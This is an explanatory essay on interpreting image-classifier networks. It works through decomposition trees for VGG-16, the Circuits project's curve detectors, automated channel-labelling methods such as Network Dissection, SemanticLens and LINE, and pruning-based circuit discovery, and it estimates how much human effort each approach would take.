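The pictures at the bottom also reveal little about the particular decision. For each channel, Cheng and colleagues counted how often it ranked in the top three for images of each category, and then divided the largest of these counts by their sum:

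D = max_c N_c / Σ_c N_c

A channel that ranks in the top three for only one category has D = 1, while one that does so equally often for each of C categories has D = 1/C. D was very small in the low layers and much larger in the high ones. So the same edge and colour channels appear below many different decisions, and someone who has read a few trees will already have seen many of the channels at the bottom of the next one.

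### Merging maps and choosing branches

Even three pictures can be repetitive if they all show the same face. To avoid this, Cheng and colleagues reduce each activation map to a mask of its strong positions. For each pair of masks, they divide the area that both cover by the area that at least one covers. If the result exceeds 0.9, the program keeps the map with the larger contribution and suppresses the other. For example, two masks of 20 positions each that share 19 score 19/21, or about 0.905, so one map is suppressed. If they share 18, they score 18/22, or about 0.82, and both maps stay.

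They found many such duplicates in the high layers and very few in the low ones. But channels that respond to the same location may be detecting different things. One might respond to the shape of a dog's head and another to its fur, and both maps would cover the head. The viewer would then see only one of the two pieces of evidence.

The display is also interactive, and the project page links to an online demo. A user who chooses one feature to split at each level sees three pictures per level, or 15 in all, instead of 363. The published example follows one such path, from "person" to channel 277 in conv5_3, then channel 255 in conv4_3, channel 216 in conv3_3 and channel 127 in conv2_2.

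A user can easily look at fifteen pictures, but has to decide which branch to follow before seeing what is below it. Someone who expects the network to use faces will probably choose the face each time and may never open the branch that would show something else.

### Comparing the contributions with ablation

A tree is of little use if the program picks the wrong channels. To check its choices, Cheng and colleagues fixed one channel at a time at its average value and measured how far the score or feature above it dropped. They treated this drop as the channel's true contribution.

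In the small example, the average of A over its nine positions is 4. Replacing every value in A with 4 reduces its part of the sum from 43 to 24, a drop of 19. The average of B is 5, and the drop is 27. These drops are well below the gAP values of 43 and 77, because ablation compares a channel with its average and gAP in effect compares it with zero. Both methods still rank B first.

Cheng and colleagues calculated the correlation between the drops and the estimates, which is 1 if the two rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. They also tried replacing αₖ with the maximum of the activation map, or with the average or maximum gradient alone. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, they got these results:

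| Step | Average activation (gAP) | Maximum activation | Average gradient | Maximum gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score to conv5_3 | 0.985 | 0.897 | 0.623 | 0.454 |
| conv5_3 to conv4_3 | 0.959 | 0.912 | 0.421 | 0.456 |
| conv4_3 to conv3_3 | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.497 | 0.567 |
| conv3_3 to conv2_2 | 0.898 | 0.864 | 0.545 | 0.594 |
| conv2_2 to conv1_2 | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.472 | 0.606 |

The results were nearly the same on PASCAL VOC, a smaller collection of photographs with categories such as person, bird and boat. There the correlation for gAP fell from 0.987 at the top to 0.893 at the bottom.

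This is good evidence for the individual steps. All of them skip layers, so the correlations include the errors from the ReLUs and pooling in between. The number of skipped layers doesn't seem to explain the decline, since the lowest step has the lowest correlation but skips only one convolutional layer. The gradient alone does much worse, presumably because a channel can have a large gradient on a photograph where it is barely active.

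However, a few very strong channels can produce a high correlation even if the others are in the wrong order. This hardly matters if the person wants only the top three channels, but it matters more with a larger N. The test also covers only one step at a time. A mistake near the top of the tree replaces everything below it with the explanation of some other feature, and these correlations don't measure how often that happens.

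The approximation makes the display practical. A tree with N = 3 needs 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 splits. The approximation takes about 50 milliseconds per split, so the whole tree takes about six seconds. Ablation takes about 10 seconds per split, so the same tree would take about 20 minutes.

Cheng and colleagues also removed the channels ranked most important from several layers of VGG-16 and measured how much accuracy fell on ImageNet. Accuracy fell more when they removed the channels gAP selected than when they removed those selected by three other methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation. They suggest that gAP does better because it passes down only the contributions of the important channels, so the rest interfere less. This test is closer to how people would use the tree, since it removes several channels together and follows their importance down from the top.

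Adebayo and colleagues proposed another test in 2018, which checks whether a method's pictures depend on what the network has learned. Some attribution methods produce much the same picture for a trained network and a random one, so their pictures can't explain what the trained network learned. Cheng and colleagues replaced the weights of a trained 18-layer residual network with random ones, layer by layer from the top. They also compared a network trained on correct labels with one trained on shuffled labels. In both cases the maps changed substantially, as they should. But they made each saliency map by adding up the gradients from all the branches, so the result doesn't extend to the sharp pictures in the tree, which come from guided backpropagation.

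### What the tree reveals about particular photographs

In the most convincing use of the method, Cheng and colleagues investigated why VGG-16 classified a photograph of a dog as a cat, with a probability of 99%. They split the score for "cat" among the channels and found that channel 328 in conv5_3 contributed most, 32.3%. Below it, the strongest channel in conv4_3 was 330, whose map was bright at the dog's ear. The image patches that activate channel 330 most were cats' ears, and the dog's ear had a similar shape. When the researchers covered the ear, the network classified the photograph as a dog, with a probability of 65%.

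An experiment on the photograph supported the cause that the tree suggested, so the explanation is more than a plausible story. A heat map could also have pointed to the ear, but it wouldn't have shown that the active channel normally responds to cats' ears. Cheng and colleagues needed both the attribution and the collected patches to show that. They didn't report results for covering any other part of the dog, so we don't know how specific the effect was. They found the cause on a single branch, two steps down, and didn't need the other 361 pictures.

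The second level can also correct a first impression. In a photograph of a boat, channel 331 in conv5_3 responded strongly to the boat, and a person would probably have labelled it a boat detector. But the conv4_3 channel that contributed most to that response was number 169, whose map covered the sea. A boat on a trailer might therefore activate channel 331 less. When Cheng and colleagues compared the maps with labelled backgrounds in PASCAL VOC, they also found typical surroundings for birds and trains.

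Cheng and colleagues also examined an adversarial image, a photograph with a small alteration designed to fool the network. VGG-16 classified the original as "picket fence" with 92% probability and the altered version as "church" with 100%. The peak values of the four main picket fence channels fell by between 4.7 and 14.5, and those of the four main church channels rose by between 5.5 and 16.4. This example is less informative than the dog's ear, because they chose the channels for supporting the two categories, so we would expect them to change when the answer does, and because the analysis never goes below conv5_3.

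### Channels that act together

One limitation that Cheng and colleagues acknowledge is that people without training may find the selected channels hard to interpret, because not every photograph is as easy to understand as the one of the person. They plan to connect the channels to concepts that people recognise. *HINT* (2022) does something similar by identifying groups of neurons that together represent one concept, such as "dog" or the more general "animal", as well as single neurons that respond to several concepts. But its hierarchy consists of concepts, so it does not replace the tree's account of how one layer feeds the next.

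The other limitation is that channels act together, so removing them one at a time can be misleading. If two channels both detect a face and the layer above needs only one of them, removing either changes nothing, so each seems unimportant. *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) makes the more general point that evidence in a convolutional network is spread over many channels and layers. The same problem weakens the ablation test, because Cheng and colleagues treated the effect of removing single channels as the truth. They suggest finding channels with overlapping maps and analysing them as a group, but leave this to future work.

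Another option is to train the network so that its channels are easier to read. *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* (2018) starts from a network in which each filter in the top convolutional layer represents one part of an object. It then learns a decision tree that shows, for each image, which parts the network used and how much each contributed. A tree of named parts is much easier to read than a tree of numbered channels. But this tree explains only the top layer, and the VGG-16 that Simonyan and Zisserman trained lacks filters that each represent one part. The method of Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, works on existing networks without retraining.

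The results above all come from the people who designed the method, and other researchers don't seem to have tested it. An undated copy of the journal's page for the paper lists only three citations.

### Three channels or sixteen

The main example keeps three channels at each step, but Cheng and colleagues claim that the reduced network closely matches the full one for 16, not for three. For each image, they split the score of the predicted category, kept the top 16 channels in every split, and let the network classify the image using only those channels. Its accuracy was similar to that of the full network, and the two gave the same answer for almost all images. Cheng and colleagues would probably have named a smaller number if it had worked as well.

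The difference between three and 16 compounds over the tree's five levels. The last column of the table below counts each channel once, however often it appears in the tree, so no layer can add more channels than it has. The layer conv1_2, for example, never adds more than 64.

| Channels kept per step | Pictures in the tree | Time to look at them | Distinct channels, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62 | 1 hour | 62 |
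| 3 | 363 | 6 hours | 184 |
| 5 | 3,905 | 8 working days | 347 |
| 8 | 37,448 | 78 working days | 520 |
| 16 | 1,118,480 | 9 years | 720 |
| All | about 558 billion | 4.7 million years | 1,472 |

The tree that Cheng and colleagues showed to match the network would take a person nine years to read for a single photograph. They did not show that the tree a person can read in a day also matches the network.

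The match at N = 16 is also weaker evidence than it appears. The selection starts from the category the full network predicted, so it favours channels that support that prediction. If the program keeps the evidence for "cat" and drops much of the evidence for "dog", the reduced network will tend to predict "cat" even where the full network gave the two categories similar scores. The test also compares only the predictions, and two networks can make the same prediction for different reasons.

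The reduced network is also not necessarily small. At N = 16 it keeps only 16 of the 512 channels in conv5_3, but the 16 splits below can select up to 256 of the 512 channels in conv4_3, and from conv3_3 down the tree has enough branches to include every channel. It is hardly surprising that the lower layers still work if most of their channels remain.

Most of the 1,118,480 pictures are repeats of the same channels, as the last column of the table shows. Merging them by channel would leave at most 720 pictures, which a person could look at in a day and a half. But the tree selects located features, and merging them by channel loses their positions. Suppose an eye channel appears below one face feature because of the left eye, and below a second face feature because of another person's eye at the edge of the photograph. After merging, a single "eye" entry is linked to both faces, with no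 record of which eye supported which face. The activation maps also differ between the two, so a single picture can only show what the channel responds to in general.

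## Can every channel be studied once instead of once per path?

The same channels appear repeatedly in the decomposition tree, so studying each channel once and recording the results in a catalogue would save a lot of work. The catalogue would have one entry per channel, describing what the channel responds to, which channels below produce that response, and which channels above use it. VGG-16 would need 4,224 entries. To explain a decision, a person would look up the channels involved instead of working out their meaning again for each photograph.

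The best-known attempt to write such a catalogue by hand is the Circuits project, which Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI began publishing in the journal Distill in 2020. They chose InceptionV1, another classifier trained on ImageNet. Distill put its size at around 10,000 "neurons", the project's word for channels, and considered this "on a scale that a group effort could attack". (Molnar counts more than 5,000 channels in the same network, presumably because the two counts include different layers.)

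### Reading a channel from its weights

Above the first layer, a weight applies to another channel, so we can't interpret it until we know what that channel responds to. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares the problem to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, where the instructions don't make sense until you name the stored values. Feature visualisations can serve as names for channels.

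The project's main example is a set of channels in an early layer called mixed3b. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls them curve detectors because they respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each one responds most strongly to a different orientation. Their main inputs are line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers.

A 5×5 grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a later one. The grid combines two layers by multiplying their weights together, which ignores the ReLU between them. If the two channels prefer the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along a curve. If they prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. So small pieces of the right curve increase the later channel's activation, and pieces that bend the other way decrease it.

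We can imitate this with a 3×3 filter and invented numbers. Suppose a channel for arches has a bias of −3 and, at each of three positions along an arch, a weight of 2 from an early arch detector and a weight of −2 from an early detector of upside-down arches.

| What is in the image | From the arch detector | From the upside-down detector | Sum with the bias | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
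| A complete arch | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| One piece of an arch | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| A texture of small rings | 6 | −6 | −3 | 0 |

We can tell from the weights and the bias that this channel needs at least two pieces of the arch and that a texture of rings won't activate it. Cheng and colleagues' tree can't show this because it omits the bias and covers only one photograph at a time.

### The evidence for curve detectors

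A person who looks at only a few pictures of a channel can easily misname it. Olah and colleagues therefore give seven kinds of evidence that the curve detectors detect curves, and suggest using the same seven for other channels.

| Evidence | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Optimised images to activate the channel | The images reliably showed curves |
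| Dataset examples | Collected ImageNet images that activate it strongly or moderately | Strong responses came from curves in the expected orientation, moderate ones from flawed or tilted curves |
| Synthetic examples | Drew curves with various orientations, curvatures and backgrounds | The channel responded only near its own orientation, and not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners |
| Joint tuning | Rotated images that activate one detector | Its response faded while that of the next detector grew |
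| Implementation | Read the weights from the layers below | The large weights form a procedure for detecting curves |
| Use | Looked at the higher channels that take input from it | These respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces |
| Handwritten circuit | Set all the weights by hand | The handmade channels behaved much like the originals |

The handwritten circuit is probably the best evidence, since it is hard to write working weights for a procedure one has misunderstood. In a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a small Python program that set the weights for hundreds of channels over five layers, ending in curve detectors. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tested these handmade detectors in *Curve Circuits* (2021) on drawn curves of many radii and orientations, and found they approximated the learned ones. Drawn curves are much simpler than photographs,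 so the two sets of detectors may still differ on real images.

Even these channels are not fully explained. Olah and colleagues found many smaller weights whose role they don't understand, and they can't rule out that something rare other than a curve also activates the channels. For one curve detector, a member of the team sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated the channel. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the channel's average response. The team attributes the rest to noisy images and to faint curves that the labeller missed. This is plausible, because attribution pictures did reveal subtle curves in many of those images, but the person's labels still didn't match the channel's activations for a large part of the data.

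The team expected to spend a week on the ten curve detectors but spent months. If every ten channels took three months, a single team would need about a century for VGG-16. But the researchers say that most channels don't need this much attention, and that they understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance. A catalogue could have a short entry for every channel and a thorough one for a few, though readers would need to know which channels had been studied only briefly.

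### Families and motifs

Many channels are variants of one another. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues call such a group a family in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020). The ten curve detectors are a family of rotated copies. In other InceptionV1 families, the channels detect the same thing in different colours or at different sizes, and the small versions are usually in earlier layers. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common, and mirror images, such as detectors for dog snouts pointing left and right, become more common.

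We can check whether channels are rotated copies of each other by rotating an image that activates one of them and seeing whether the others respond in turn. If they do, a person needs to study only one of them closely.

The saving is greater for the links between channels. Ten early curve detectors and ten later ones form 100 linked pairs, each with its own grid of weights. If the detectors in each layer are exact rotated copies of one another, each grid depends only on the angle between the two detectors' orientations, apart from a rotation of the grid itself. There are ten possible angles, so ten grids describe all 100 links. With n copies in each layer, the number of grids to study falls from n² to n.

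Some patterns also recur among unrelated channels, and the project calls these motifs. One motif is a union over cases. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate channels over three layers, and the two sides inhibit each other. A later channel takes input from both and responds to a dog's head facing either way. Someone who knows this pattern will recognise it more quickly elsewhere, for example in channels that detect an edge regardless of which side is darker.

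Olah tested the dog circuit by removing the detector for a head and neck facing right, and the network then misclassified animals facing right. A correct account of a circuit should let researchers predict results like this, and such predictions are much easier to check than a general claim about how a network works.

However, researchers have to look through the channels to find families, which is much of the work that families are supposed to save. Some families also lack an expected member or have one whose connections differ slightly from the rest. Anyone who studied only one member would miss these exceptions.

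One solution is to build the copies into the network. Olah and colleagues trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half the channels had to come in sets of 16 rotated copies. It learned counterparts of several families that form without this constraint, including curve detectors and object boundary detectors. They had predicted this, so it supports their reading of InceptionV1. However, the network's accuracy was "abysmal", which they attribute to not tuning it.

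### How much of InceptionV1 they covered

The team sorted the 1,056 channels in the first five layers into families such as edges, colour contrasts, lines, curves and boundaries. One family responds where fine detail meets a smooth area. These channels puzzled the researchers at first, but seem to help the network find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

The researchers thought some of the families were real groups and used others mainly for convenience. They studied some channels for months and many others for only a few minutes. The fifth layer was particularly hard to sort because many of its channels respond to patterns that are more complex than simple shapes or textures but not specific to any object.

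In his 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 channels "quite well", including about 80% of those in early vision. If early vision means the first five layers, the team understood about 850 channels there and had some 200 left to explain. The other 2,150 or so understood channels would be about a quarter of those in the rest of the network. These are the team's own estimates, and "quite well" is a loose standard.

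The nine articles in the series catalogue only part of the network. The family list covers about a tenth of the channels, and the last article, *Weight Banding*, notes that the project had mostly studied very small pieces of the network. Olah invited researchers to understand one network completely because, he said, no human being understood any non-trivial neural network.

### Labelling channels with software

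Software can label channels much faster than people can. An early method, Network Dissection, compares each channel with a list of known concepts. For *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) assembled images in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most of the marks apply to individual pixels.

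The program runs all the images through the network and finds the strongest 0.5% of each channel's values. It enlarges the feature maps to the size of the images and compares the regions covered by these strong values with the marked areas for every concept. The score is the area in both divided by the area in at least one, the same measure of overlap that Cheng and colleagues use to find duplicate maps.

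The concept with the highest score becomes the channel's label if the score exceeds 0.04. The procedure needs only forward passes, so the compute it requires barely depends on the number of paths.

Zhou and colleagues checked the program's labels on AlexNet, a classifier with five convolutional layers. People had written short descriptions of its channels after looking at the image patches that activate them most. Other people then judged whether these descriptions were valid. For channels with valid descriptions, raters saw either the human description or the program's label, without knowing which, and voted on whether it fitted most of the patches.

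| Layer | Channels with a valid human description | Votes for the human description | Votes for the program's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

In total, people found valid descriptions for 882 of the 1,376 channels, or 64%. The program did worse than people in every layer, and worst in the lowest layers. The Circuits project had its best coverage in the early layers, so the two approaches partly complement each other. For example, someone who studies the weights can describe a channel as detecting "a curve open to the lower left", even though the program's list has no such entry.

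A fixed list also produces labels that are close but wrong. When the Circuits team looked at such labels for InceptionV1, they found a channel in mixed3b that best matched "cat" but appeared to detect whiskers pointing left. Many apparent curve and boundary detectors in the same layer weakly matched objects that such an early layer could hardly detect.

Cataloguing single channels makes sense only if they are better units than arbitrary mixtures of channels. Zhou and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating the 256 channels of AlexNet's conv5, so that each new channel was a weighted mixture of the old ones. The mixtures contained the same information but matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Individual channels therefore have some special status, although other work has found channels that respond to several unrelated things.

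### The labels in VGG-16

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues applied Network Dissection to a version of the running example, VGG-16, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They replaced the hand-marked images with a program that marks 1,825 concepts in any image, and used the strongest 1% of each channel's values. In conv5_3 they found channels for 51 kinds of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours. Sometimes several channels share a concept, such as "airplane" or "head".

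The channels match their labeled concepts only loosely. At the minimum score of 0.04, two regions of equal size would share only about 8% of their area. Channel 150, the airplane detector, scored 0.09. Scores are low partly because the method always gives a channel a region covering 1% of all positions. If a concept such as sky covered 25% of positions, even a channel that responded only to sky could score no more than 0.04. In a separate test, a simple threshold on channel 150's highest value separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

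Bau and colleagues then removed channels to test whether the network uses what the labels describe. For "ski resort", the four channels whose removal hurt recognition most were labeled snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows how well the network could tell ski resorts from other scenes, and how often it chose the correct scene out of all 365.

| Channels removed from conv5_3 | Ski resort or not (guessing: 50%) | All 365 scenes (guessing: 0.27%) |
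|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty channels are thus nearly enough to recognise a ski resort, and the rest of the network works almost as well without them. Results were similar for the other scenes. When Bau and colleagues removed a scene's 20 most important channels, accuracy fell to 53.0% on average, and when they kept only those 20, it fell by 3.6 percentage points.

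This result favours a catalogue, because a person could look up 20 channels in a few minutes. But the yes-or-no question is much easier than choosing among 365 scenes, and the test leaves the twelve convolutional layers below conv5_3 intact. A person who reads "snow, mountains, houses, trees" learns which evidence the network used, but not how it recognised the snow.

### From word lists to language models

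Later methods try to avoid fixed lists of marked concepts. MILAN, from 2022, describes channels in free text, using a captioning model trained on descriptions that people wrote for channels. CLIP-Dissect, from 2023, uses CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a common space where a picture of a dog lies close to the word "dog". CLIP-Dissect compares the images that activate a channel most with a large set of possible labels, and nobody has to mark any pixels. In MAIA, from 2024, a multimodal language model runs a series of experiments to find out what a channel responds to. It can select example images, generate new ones and edit them.

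Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use CLIP, or a similar model, to make the whole catalogue searchable. For each channel k, their program SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most and crops them to the part responsible. It then averages their positions in the common space:

ϑₖ = (1/n) Σ F(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is one of the n cropped images and F(xᵢ) is its position, a long list of numbers. In the ImageNet experiments, 30 images were enough for a stable average. The program compares ϑₖ with the positions of possible labels and picks the closest, or none if they are all too far away. A user can also type a concept to find the channels closest to it.

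SemanticLens also calculates how relevant each channel was to a particular prediction, so a user can go from a decision to the labelled channels that contributed to it, and then to the training images that activate them. This is close to what a person would want from a catalogue. The averaging is a weak point, because if half of a channel's images show cats and half show cars, their average may not be close to either word.

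More recent methods generate images to test their own labels. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) starts with ten ImageNet categories for each channel, five that activate it strongly and five chosen at random. A language model uses their scores to propose a new concept. An image generator makes five pictures of it, and the channel's average activation on these is the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model tries to summarise the three best concepts in a more general one, and the program returns the concept with the highest score. In one case, the method moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting", which activated the channel more, and then to "physical exercise". On average, about a quarter of the labels were concepts missing from the predefined lists.

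At this rate, LINE needs 55 new pictures per channel, or about 232,000 for VGG-16. No person has to look at them, and the program needs only the channel's activations. It can label every channel separately, so the work grows in proportion to the number of channels.

Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with three other methods on 100 channels from each of several networks. The three were CLIP-Dissect; INVERT, which needs labelled images; and Describe-and-Dissect, in which one model describes the image crops that activate a channel most strongly and another summarises the descriptions. The table gives the results for the last layer of channels in two versions of the residual network ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet and the other on scenes.

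| Method | AUC, ImageNet | Correlation, ImageNet | AUC, scenes | Correlation, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.97 | 0.081 | 0.94 | 0.036 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.87 | 0.033 | 0.89 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.88 | 0.048 | 0.84 | 0.016 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.85 | 0.066 | 0.84 | 0.057 |

The AUC is the probability that a generated picture of the labelled concept activates the channel more than a control picture does, so guessing would give 0.5. LINE has the highest AUC, which is not very surprising because it chooses labels by how strongly generated pictures activate the channel. The correlation is a more independent test of whether a channel is more active on images that another image-and-text model rates as fitting its label better. Describe-and-Dissect has a higher correlation than LINE on the scene network, but all the correlations are very low.

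A label can therefore name something that strongly activates a channel but be of little use for predicting the channel's value on an ordinary image. The correlations may be low partly because most images are unrelated to a given label and the small differences among them are noise. Still, someone using the catalogue to explain a decision will often encounter channels at ordinary values. A label based on the images that activate a channel most strongly leaves out the moderate activations, which the Circuits team did examine for its curve detectors.

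Researchers are still working on better labels. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), for example, uses channels from two residual networks to study whether image-and-text models produce better labels when they also receive contrastive examples. None of these labeling methods explains how one channel uses another.

### Labels do not explain the links

If we had a perfect label for every channel in VGG-16, we would know that one channel detects eyes and another detects faces, but not whether the face channel uses the eye channel, or whether an eye is enough to activate it. That information is in the 1,634,304 links between channels. The number of links grows with the square of the network's width, while the number of labels grows only in proportion to the width.

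Olah defines reverse engineering as understanding all the channels correctly and then understanding the weights that connect them, two steps he calls "not at all easy". Labelling software helps only with the first step. The second depends on the first, because a weight between two mislabelled channels will lead to a wrong conclusion. Olah and colleagues point out that if each channel has five unrelated meanings, a single link between two channels stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

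Defenders of the project can reply that a person needn't look at every link, because families of channels make many links equivalent. A rough estimate for VGG-16 could assume that every channel in the first three stages belongs to a family of ten and every channel in the last two to a mirrored pair. A person could also look only at the strongest links into each channel. If we keep ten per channel, the total number of links grows in proportion to the width instead of its square. The times again assume one picture a minute.

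| Links to look at | Number in VGG-16 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All linked pairs | 1,634,304 | 14 years |
| One of each equivalent group, with the families above | about 740,000 | 6 years |
| The ten strongest into each channel | 41,600 | 87 working days |

Grouping channels into families helps less than one might expect, because 88% of the links are in the last two stages, where rotated copies are rare if VGG-16 resembles InceptionV1. The estimate also overstates the savings, since it puts every channel in a family.

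Keeping only the strongest links saves far more, but it is a good summary only if the other links don't matter. Voss and colleagues usually look at the largest weights and admit that they don't know how much the many small ones contribute. A small weight can also have a large effect if the channel below is very active. In the lower layers of VGG-16, where nearly all channels contribute, keeping ten links would leave out many channels that contribute.

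Voss and colleagues hope that training could produce networks with far fewer links, but they call it speculative whether conclusions about such sparse networks would apply to ordinary ones. For existing networks, they sometimes combine the channels of a layer into a few weighted groups. For instance, six of the detectors for a change from fine to coarse detail depend largely on two groups, one for fine detail and one for coarse. This makes the six easy to understand together. But every set of channels needs its own groups, and a group can mix opposite things, so the results are hard to combine into an account of the whole network.

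Skipping layers to save work can make opposite effects cancel, just as it can in the tree. A boundary detector responds to a change between fine and coarse detail in either direction, so a channel for fine detail two layers below raises the detector's activation in one case and lowers it in the other. When Voss and colleagues multiply the weights of successive layers, these effects can cancel, and the detector can seem unaffected by the channel.

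Researchers disagree about whether the full programme is worth attempting. Olah and colleagues describe sceptics who believe that networks rely mainly on texture or imperceptible patterns, or that the channels people can understand matter less than the rest. The VGG-16 results are some evidence against the second view, because Bau and colleagues found that channels important to many scenes matched concepts better than other channels did. But that result concerns single channels in one layer, and a sceptic could accept all the labels and still doubt that anyone will understand the links between channels.

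Olah and colleagues hope that, with enough effort, researchers could break down claims about a whole network into claims about small circuits, each of which they could test. The curve detectors and dog heads are evidence that this works for small circuits. To explain an arbitrary decision, researchers would also need to know which circuits it involves, and a catalogue alone doesn't provide that. The entry for an eye channel might list dozens of channels that use it, while only two or three mattered for a given photograph.

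## Can software find the small part of the network that matters?

A catalogue doesn't show which channels matter for a particular task, such as recognising dogs, but a program can search for them. This method, called automatic circuit discovery, removes parts of the network, checks whether the rest can still do the task, and returns a smaller network that can. The decomposition tree keeps a fixed number of channels per step for one photograph, whereas these searches usually use a set of images and can keep as much of the network as the task requires.

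### How the search works

The user chooses some images and a number to preserve, such as the score for "dog" on 50 photographs of dogs. The user also decides whether the program may remove whole channels or single links, and what replaces the removed values, usually zero or an average. The program then scores every channel or link, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and runs the reduced network on the images. If the result is close enough to the original, the program tries keeping fewer. It doesn't retrain the remaining weights, because retraining would produce a different network from the one the user wants to explain.

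Scoring by ablation takes one forward pass per image for every channel or link. With 2,000 images, VGG-16 would need about 8.4 million passes for its channels and 3.3 billion for its links. At roughly 20 milliseconds per pass, the speed at which Cheng and colleagues removed channels, scoring the links would take two years. Gradients give approximate scores for all the links at once, with one forward and one backward pass per image, so the 2,000 images take a couple of minutes.

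Both approaches are also common in research on language models. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced an algorithm that kept 68 of the 32,000 links in the language model GPT-2 Small. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. *Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Atkinson and Prakash, 2024) describes how that algorithm removes links step by step, and how a later method replaces the ablations with a faster approximation.

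Scores for single links don't identify the smallest combination of links that works. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) compares several ways to search for a small combination. The table applies the paper's formulas to VGG-16 and counts how many times the program would have to test a reduced network.

| Search | What we know about the result | Tests for 4,224 channels | Tests for 1,634,304 links |
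|---|---|---|---|
| Put the parts in a list and find by repeated halving how much of it can go | At least one remaining part is indispensable | 13 | 21 |
| Try to remove each part once | The circuit is usually smaller, but some parts may still be unnecessary | 4,224 | 1,634,304 |
| Repeat this until nothing more can go | No single part can go, but a pair might | Up to 8.9 million | Up to 1.3 trillion |
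| Try every combination | It is the smallest possible circuit | A number with 1,272 digits | A number with 491,975 digits |

Nobody can run the last search on a network of this size, so in practice the "smallest" circuit is the smallest one found using a particular shortcut.

### Pruning a network down to one channel

The Circuits project explained a car channel in InceptionV1 by its links from three channels below it, which detect windows, wheels and car bodies. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) ask what justifies leaving out all the other links, and how much of the car channel's response would remain without them. Their method measures how much of any channel's response remains, and traces the links down to the pixels.

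They score each link by the values a that it adds to the channel above it:

S = average over positions of |a × ∂f/∂a|

Here f is the response they want to preserve. Cheng and colleagues multiply values by gradients in the same way, but Hamblin and colleagues take the absolute value before averaging. Links that lower a channel's activation can therefore score as highly as links that raise it. In the invented arch detector, the links with weights of −2 could survive the pruning. A ranking by positive contributions would drop them, and the pruned network would no longer show why a texture of rings doesn't activate the channel.

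Hamblin and colleagues tested 60 channels in each of several networks, including AlexNet, VGG-11, Inception and ResNet-18. They scored the links on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two per category, and kept between 99% and 0.1% of the links leading to each channel. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between the channel's original activations and its activations in the pruned network. This link score and two other gradient-based scores worked about equally well, and all three beat ranking links by weight size. This is some evidence against identifying a circuit by its largest weights, as people often do by hand.

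Channels differed a lot in how far they could be pruned. In a version of AlexNet trained to have many weights near zero, all 896 channels in the last three convolutional layers kept a correlation above 0.99 with their original responses after losing half their links. With further pruning, some channels quickly lost their original response, while others kept it with only 0.1% of their links.

The best example is channel 56 in AlexNet's third layer. It depends on 12,864 links, but the pruned version needs only 13 of them to produce activations highly correlated with the original channel's. The circuit fits into one diagram, from the pixels to the channel. Its strongest links detect a magenta dot slightly right of centre. The feature visualisation of the original channel looks far more complicated, and a person would probably have given the channel a different name.

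A person can read 13 links in a few minutes, but this channel has only two layers below it, and 13 is about 0.1% of its links. A channel in VGG-16's conv5_3 depends on 1,372,864 links. Reading 0.1% of them, about 1,400, would take three working days at one link a minute. The correlation also shows only that the activations rise and fall together. A pruned channel with a tenth of its original activation could still have a correlation of 1, but the layer above would respond to it very differently.

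### Circuits for a concept

*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) starts from a concept instead of a channel. The user supplies a few example images, and the program traces which channels depend on which across the layers. It measures each connection by multiplying activations by gradients, as Rajaram explains in a poster. This produces one circuit for whatever the examples have in common.

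To test a circuit, the researchers either corrupt the connections between its first two layers or remove all its channels. In one application, removing a circuit from CLIP protected it from attacks that use misleading text in an image. This shows that a circuit can be useful even if nobody understands how its channels work together, since making CLIP ignore text only requires knowing which channels to remove.

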